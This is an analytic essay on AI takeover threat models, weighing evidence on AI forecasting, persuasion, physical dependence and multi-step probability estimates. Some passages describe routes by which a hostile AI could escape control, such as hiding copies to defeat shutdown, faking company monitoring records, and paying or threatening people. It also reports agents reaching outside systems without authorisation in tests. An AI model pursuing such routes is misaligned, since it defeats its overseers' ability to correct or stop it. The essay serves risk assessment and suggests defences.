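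How much this failure weakens the general claim depends on its cause. If diamond is just a bad material, a system could use another one, and the general claim would be barely weakened. *grey goo is unlikely*, a critique of machines that are supposed to outdo living cells, raises several objections of this limited kind. For example, a microscopic machine cannot keep one part hot enough to melt metal while the part beside it stays cool, and machines that needed a rare element would soon run short of it, as algae often run short of iron. A designer could avoid both problems by choosing a different machine.

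If the scenario fails because new machines need years of experiments in well-equipped laboratories, the same problem weakens every plan that relies on a secret invention. On the present evidence, this is the more likely way for it to fail. Some self-copying machine better than a bacterium is probably possible, and a superintelligence might well design one eventually, but there is little evidence that it could do so in secret, within months, using only an internet connection and a few unwitting helpers. A slower plan using ordinary robots and factories could avoid this objection, but the system would have to keep people working for it while it built them.

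## Which practical obstacles have given way, and which have held?

A system that needs people to work for it has to persuade them and foresee how everyone else will respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not get much better than trained people at either task. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate species. Researchers have since tested AI against skilled people at both tasks.

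Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its power (how far it can change the world around it). *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that more capability inevitably brings more power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine who uses an AI system and under what constraints.

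Their prediction, however, is about capability. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes them as predicting that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They are most confident when the humans work in teams, especially teams "augmented with simple automated tools". They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reason that chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that people are already close to the limit.

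### Forecasting

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better than other people. Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute now runs ForecastBench, which compares people and AI systems on questions that nobody can answer yet. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose chatbots a little over 61.

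AI quickly caught up with human forecasters. In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

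These results do not refute the prediction as worded, since AI only tied on ForecastBench. Entrants to the Metaculus Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions covered oil prices and a virus outbreak as well as politics. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, calls such tournament results "more like exhibition results". The placings also fit a tie between AI and humans. If half of the strongest entrants were AI systems, and all were equally good, AI would take at least three of the top five places half the time.

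Later reports are slightly more favourable to AI. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI matched superforecasters, though it relied mostly on people who sell AI forecasts. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on standard questions. If AI forecasters begin to consistently beat people at predicting elections and wars, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong.

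*AI and Its Consequences*, which takes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction to cover at least a decade, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Refuting the prediction would be harder, because the 60% figure is for outperforming most trained humans working without AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams with tools.

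If people are close to the limit at forecasting, AI should catch up with the best of them and then stop improving. Parity in 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reason and the opposite view equally well, and we will know more in the next year or two. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. This might mean that little remained to predict. The post replies that sports leagues go to great lengths to keep results uncertain, and that even the small gain on sports was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. It gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

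The standard forecasting questions may not be the ones that matter for a takeover. A system planning one would mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how a government would respond if it discovered a stolen copy of the system. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year before the November essay and found that it did significantly worse on them. Experts there who were consulted for the essay said that AI was improving but probably still behind the best superforecasters. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup also extend only about four months ahead, and capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

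### Persuasion

AI has advanced further in persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

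AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The researchers compared this with several groups of human persuaders, most of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Most then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

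| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The bottom row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average across all three experiments. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

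The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

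This suggests that limiting how much an AI system can write, and how fast, is an easy precaution for anyone who has to question one they don't trust. The precaution worked against the AI systems of 2026, but a much more persuasive system might be able to convince someone in only fifty words.

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus they received. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

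These experiments show that AI can out-persuade trained people in conversation, but they barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Donors lose a few pence, which is against their interest in a narrow sense, but most people who give to a children's charity approve of doing so. A proper test would require persuading people to do something they would clearly regret, such as handing over their savings, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. Criminals regularly try to persuade people to do such things, so records of fraud may eventually provide better evidence than laboratory experiments can.

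The effects of persuasion also fade. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, most of them ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

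These figures fall far short of the "fairly easy" control over most people that a commenter on Jason Crawford's essay imagined. A short-lived effect could be enough for a takeover plan that needs one guard to make one mistake, but not for a plan that needs thousands of engineers to stay at work for years. The system would have to keep talking to the engineers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. The experiments also don't show how AI would fare against a colleague or friend the listener already trusts, because all the persuaders were strangers.

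An AI may not need a guard to let it out, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had reached outside systems without authorisation during tests.

### More code, fewer releases

AI now writes code very quickly, but the supply of finished software has grown much more slowly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

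A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that coding makes up a share s of the work behind a release, and that AI makes coding g times as fast but leaves the rest of the work unchanged. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/g)

A rise of 180% makes g equal to 2.8, which would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% in total, because people would still have to do the other 64%, such as deciding what to build and testing whether it works. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the largest increase in the study and more activity is not quite the same as more speed.

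The missing downloads fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Programmers could do much more, but the effect on users was smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor have since made a bolder claim in a June 2026 essay, listed in *The newsletter at a glance*, called *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The study is good evidence that AI hasn't replaced them but much weaker evidence that it won't, because AI may learn to do the testing and planning too. A hostile system could also skip some of the work that slows companies down, such as finding customers and getting a manager's approval, though it would still need its programs to work.

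### Electricity, chips and repair

Physical dependence on people has changed less, but it involves several obstacles, some much more urgent than others. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, electricity would be the first problem for an AI system. A data centre typically has batteries that last for minutes and enough diesel for a day or two. After that it needs the grid, which needs people to deliver fuel, repair lines and balance supply and demand.

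The chips would last much longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained an AI system on about 16,000 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, but software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from engineers. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, the system would have lost under 3% of them in that time, and at that rate it would take about four years to lose half.

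Engineers can also reduce the need for repairs. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it for two years. The company reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, perhaps because there was no oxygen to corrode them and nobody to knock them. So a data centre can already run for two years with no human inside it, although this one got its electricity through a cable from a grid that people maintained.

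A site with its own solar panels and spare chips might run for years without people, so the need for repairs there is a weaker objection than critics often suppose. The need for new chips remains a strong objection, because nobody has come close to automating the whole chain of mines and factories required to make them.

### RAND's four conditions

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND report that Vermeer wrote with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon and described in Scientific American, lists four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction. One is the ability to carry on without people. The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

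This was a sensible method, because one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. In all three cases they found extinction very hard to bring about, since people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, but they could not rule it out. Greenhouse gases, for example, could still cause extinction, although the system would need a huge chemical industry to make enough of them. That industry would be difficult to hide, and people would have time to respond.

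Evidence from 2026 shows much more progress on some of RAND's conditions than on others. AI has become better at persuading people, though the effect fades. AI agents have accessed computers without permission, but this falls well short of control over weapons or chemical plants. AI systems have made little progress towards surviving without human support. The tests in this section do not measure the remaining condition, that the system has extinction as its objective.

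If a system needs all four, progress on one cannot make up for a lack of another. So a critic who says that a system could not cause extinction today can point to electricity and chips, even if she grants every claim about persuasion. But this does not answer the Existential Risk Observatory's objection that a system could take control without causing extinction.

### Chances to intervene

RAND's conditions also suggest places where people could stop a dangerous system. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and fail to switch it off. The system would also need access to weapons. People could intervene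 at each of these points, and so can prevent the disaster.

Blake Richards and three colleagues made a version of this argument in 2023, saying that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on us for energy and chips as we depend on plants for oxygen. But that dependence would only give the system a reason to keep some people alive and working, not to leave them free. We control plants even though we depend on them, and we clear forests when we want the land for something else.

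Swoboda and colleagues reject all the checkpoints after someone builds a superintelligence. They point out that Bostrom's definition also covers planning and persuasion, and conclude that such a system "is likely to find ways to acquire resources without human assistance". It could make money on financial markets, deceive people with fake videos, break into military networks and hide copies of itself in many places.

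Several of these are real possibilities, but the conclusion does not follow from the definition. A system that earns a fortune on the stock market still has to pay somebody to build the power station, and a system that deceives people still depends on their help. The argument moves from superior capability to power, a step that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, and it resembles the strong form of the smarter-system reply.

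Hidden copies are a better answer to the proposal to switch the system off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" People might notice but be unable to find every copy, or be unwilling to shut down the hospitals and power grids that had come to rely on the system. The off switch is therefore a weak safeguard once copies have spread. Every copy would still depend on new chips, so that may remain a strong constraint.

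Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes better use of the argument by treating each obstacle in the story of Sable as something people could strengthen. If Sable's makers had stopped when it began to reason in a language they could not read, Sable would have had more difficulty hiding its aims. Tighter security would have made it harder for Sable to steal a copy of itself, and better-protected laboratories would have made it harder to start a pandemic. Kraus also suggests having cheap AI systems read everything a more capable system writes. None of these measures is certain to work, but each would force the system to solve another problem without being noticed.

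Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence, more promising. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that developers might not recognise a dangerous system in advance, because new abilities often surprise them, and that competing companies might not cooperate. An open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, and none did.

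The refusal shows that companies will not stop just because outsiders ask them to. It is weaker evidence about what they or their governments would do after an accident that killed people. But some checkpoints might pass without an accident to draw attention to them. A fully automated economy would probably come about through thousands of ordinary purchases, such as robots for a warehouse or a mine. Each purchase would make sense to the buyer, and no one would have to decide whether AI systems should be able to operate without people.

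## How can a threat model avoid relying on unlimited power?

A threat model can assume that an AI system has only abilities that people already have, and ask what a very large number of copies could do. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He thinks superintelligence would be dangerous too, but wants to show that the danger does not depend on it. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

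### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that developing, or "training", an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Once a company has trained the system, it can use the same computers to run copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

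The computation that trained one system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Computers that took a year to train the system could run 300 million copies at once, and computers fast enough to train it in 100 days could run more than a billion.

Both inputs are guesses that Karnofsky adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computation needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in her central estimate. Her figure would allow only about 30 million copy-years. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, projects that the largest feasible training run will grow from about 10^27 operations in 2026 to 10^30 in 2034. Karnofsky's training figure is therefore believable for the next decade, but about a thousand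 times too large for today.

José Luis Ricón (2022), in *Set Sail For Fail?*, objects that estimating how many copies of a model could run by counting operations ignores memory. OpenAI's GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and the 1,024 processors he assumes were used to train it had about 33,000 gigabytes in total. They could hold only about 90 copies, although they were fast enough to run tens of thousands. But one copy in memory can work on many tasks at once, as the copies behind commercial chatbots do. Each task then needs memory only for its own text, which for GPT-3 is at most about 10 gigabytes, so the processors could have handled around 3,000 long tasks at once. Ricón is right that memory can be the tighter limit, but he exaggerates how tight it is.

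Estimates for real companies also vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared the amount of text that OpenAI's models produced in 2025 with how much a person thinks in a working day. Its estimate was about 7 million workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks the models could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives about 100,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. A hundred thousand tireless experts would be a formidable opponent for a company or a small country, but Karnofsky's conclusion about humanity as a whole relies on a population closer to the high estimates.

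He also sets aside motive and supposes that the copies cooperate to overthrow us. This is a reasonable way to study one part of the problem, but cooperation on that scale would be hard to hide. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away in a given year, we could expect about 300 leaks that year. But copies of one system might all behave alike, so there could instead be no leaks or millions of them.

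Karnofsky writes that a large population of AIs would probably "find some way to achieve security from human shutdown". This is close to the strong form of the smarter-system reply, except that it relies on the number of AIs rather than their intelligence. His appendix is better because it describes what the AIs might do. They could use payments or threats to get people to rent buildings and servers for them, or fake the records of a company's computers so that its managers thought they were doing ordinary work. A security engineer could test the second plan by having an AI system try it against a real company's monitoring.

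### Risk without speculative technology

Ricón reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that pessimists about technology are right. The system he imagines cannot build nanomachines better than living things, improve itself much, or manipulate people better than the best human con artist. But it thinks roughly 100 times as fast as a person, has an excellent memory and is very good at planning. He compares it to Google with all its employees linked by telepathy and sped up a hundredfold, and thinks it could threaten humanity if it had enough time. He assumes somebody has given the system a harmful goal so that he can concentrate on what it could do.

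In one of Ricón's scenarios, the system uses a stolen identity to register a company online and poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. It hires someone to represent it in person and employs people to build robots until the robots can run the factory. Because the story includes employees, payments and equipment, a critic can look for weak points, and Ricón finds some himself. Employees would talk about how quickly the company was progressing, and someone would eventually notice a fully automated factory. He also doubts that anyone could design good robots without trial and error and on-site experts.

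Ricón rejects the assumption that a superintelligence "will always find a way". He argues that we know the relevant laws of physics fairly well, and that human society probably has few large regularities that a system could exploit in ways nobody has imagined. He makes an exception for software. In 2021, researchers described an attack that took over phones with a malicious file, which used an old image format to build a working computer inside the phone's memory. Almost nobody would have thought of that in advance. So he would take seriously an unknown way into a phone, but not a plan to start a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, an example he quotes from another writer.

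Ricón also points out that a system's power depends on its surroundings. A data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. People can therefore reduce the risk by changing the surroundings, for instance by securing the largest data centres and using AI to find software flaws before an attacker does. One of his reviewers, Ivan Vendrov, objected that this was like making self-driving cars safe by building taller barriers along the road. Ricón agrees that making the machine safe is normally cheaper, but answers that we would still need protection from people who build a dangerous one on purpose. The influence of surroundings is a good reason to estimate the chance of a takeover for a system in a particular world, and not for the system alone.

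### Checking a claim that "it would find a way"

A person who hears that a system would find a way past some obstacle can check the claim as follows.

1. Name the obstacle precisely enough that people could agree on whether the system had overcome it.
2. Decide whether it is a hard limit or a practical constraint, which skill may reduce.
3. Fix the time, money, equipment and human help that the system has.
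4. Estimate the chances of existence, discovery and execution separately.
5. Give the defenders tools comparable to the attacker's.
6. Say which observations would change the estimates, and by roughly how much.

A threat model might claim that a system could keep electricity and chip production going without human workers. A precise version is that, ten years after the first human-level system, machines could run enough power stations, mines and chip factories to replace worn-out chips indefinitely, with no person working anywhere in the supply chain. The need for human workers is a practical constraint, since no law of physics requires people to do this work.

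Suppose the system has millions of copies, plenty of money, and ten years in which people still build whatever it orders. It would need many robots to replace the workers in its supply chain. According to Epoch AI, robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and most demonstrations show them doing a specific task in a setting they were trained for. A robot that is five times slower but works 20 hours a day does half as much as a person who works eight. If the supply chain now needs 20 million people, replacing them would take 40 million such robots.

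Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots cannot be copied like software, and study how long factories take to build and how many parts suppliers can deliver. If factories made 100,000 suitable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, the total would reach 40 million in the ninth year. If output doubled every six months, it would take about five years. The ten-year limit therefore matters a lot, and a system that had to finish in two years would almost certainly fail if it relied on building this many robots.

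Suppose there is a 95% chance that some set of machines could do all the work, and a 60% chance that the system would find workable designs and learn the unwritten factory skills in time. These probabilities are only illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

The chance of execution depends on the defenders. Governments and companies would have AI systems too, which could inspect the robots' software and notice if one customer was ordering machines for every stage of chip production. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of carrying out the plan if those systems work loyally for people, and a 40% chance if they help the attacker or look away. Karnofsky worries about the second possibility. If the two are equally likely, the chance of execution is 25%, and

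0.95 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 14%

Someone who forgot about the defenders' AI systems would have used 40% for execution and arrived at 23%.

If robots ran a chip factory for three months without anyone going in, we might raise the 60% for discovery to 85%, and the result would rise to 20%. If robots in 2030 still needed retraining for every new building, we might lower it to 30%, and the result would fall to 7%. None of these figures is the chance of a catastrophe, since the system would also need a reason to attack. But two people who disagree about the result can compare their estimates for each factor to see where they differ.

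### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied probabilities in the same way to estimate the whole risk. His argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They need not be better than people at everything. Each probability in the table assumes the premises above it are true.

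| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
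| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. He stresses that his numbers are tentative and that most of the people he discusses them with were already worried about AI.

An assumption of unlimited power would most directly affect the fifth premise. Carlsmith gives it 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from control of the world. Someone who thinks nothing could stop such systems would replace the 40% with 100%, raising the total from 5% to 13%. If they instead thought people would nearly always regain control, they might put 10%, and the total would be 1.3%. Carlsmith's case for serious risk therefore does not depend on an unstoppable machine, and believing in one would not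 bring the total near certainty if his other premises stayed the same.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is "a doomed methodology". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

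One failed forecast is weak evidence against a method, particularly when critics choose it because it failed. But the gap between 25% and 75% illustrates why later stages are hard to estimate. The forecaster has to imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, and people tend to change their minds too little in response to events they only imagine.

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose robots must learn to repair power lines, operate mines and maintain chip factories. We think they are equally likely to be good learners, with a 90% chance of success at each job, or poor learners, with a 10% chance. Before we see any results, each job has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if the robots master power lines, they are probably good learners, so their chance of running the mines rises to 82%. If they manage that too, their chance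 with the chip factories is 89%. The correct product is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

The multiplication was sound in both cases, but the first calculation used the wrong numbers. The programmer Jeff Kaufman makes this defence of his own staged estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called the estimate, of the chance that a company could freeze Kaufman's body and somebody could later revive him as a computer simulation, "ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman says he did adjust the later steps. For example, he thought the simulation was unlikely to be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He adds that businesses often estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, which works better than guessing the total.

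People also avoid extreme probabilities. A person who never goes above 80% for any step can make a nearly certain event look unlikely by dividing it into five steps, because 0.8^5 is about 33%. It helps to estimate the total directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two answers differ. Carlsmith did something similar when he restated his argument once with fewer premises and once in terms of the chance that things go well.

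### Three routes in place of one

Yudkowsky also objects that a list of required steps leaves out alternative routes. The 14% in the worked case was the chance of success using robots in existing power stations and factories. The system might instead design new factories around simpler, specialised machines, or stockpile enough chips and solar panels to last while it slowly built its own industry. Suppose each of these routes also has a 14% chance of success.

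If the three routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.86^3, or 36%. But they probably share a difficult step, such as building machines that can deal with repairs they have never seen. Let c be the chance of succeeding at the shared step, and r the chance that a route then works. The chance that at least one of the three works is

c × (1 − (1 − r)^3)

Each route on its own has a chance of c × r, which stays at 14% throughout the table.

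| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| They all succeed or fail together | 14% |
| They share a step with a 20% chance | 19% |
| They share a step with a 40% chance | 29% |
| They are independent | 36% |

Alternative routes can therefore more than double the estimate or hardly change it. To find out which, a defender has to say what each route requires, and a critic who dismisses one route has to check whether the same objection applies to the others.

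Counting routes can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that small overestimates accumulate when someone combines many routes. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%, but someone who estimates 14% for each will get about 78%. The post adds that people seldom do this calculation and just say that there are many ways the outcome could happen.

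A threat model can also assign a probability to success by routes nobody has thought of. Suppose the three named routes together have a 29% chance of success, and that if they all failed, the system would have a 10% chance of succeeding in some way we cannot name. The total is then 36%. Someone who says that the system would surely find another way is replacing that 10% with 100%, which makes the total 100% regardless of what anyone learns about robots, factories or defenders.
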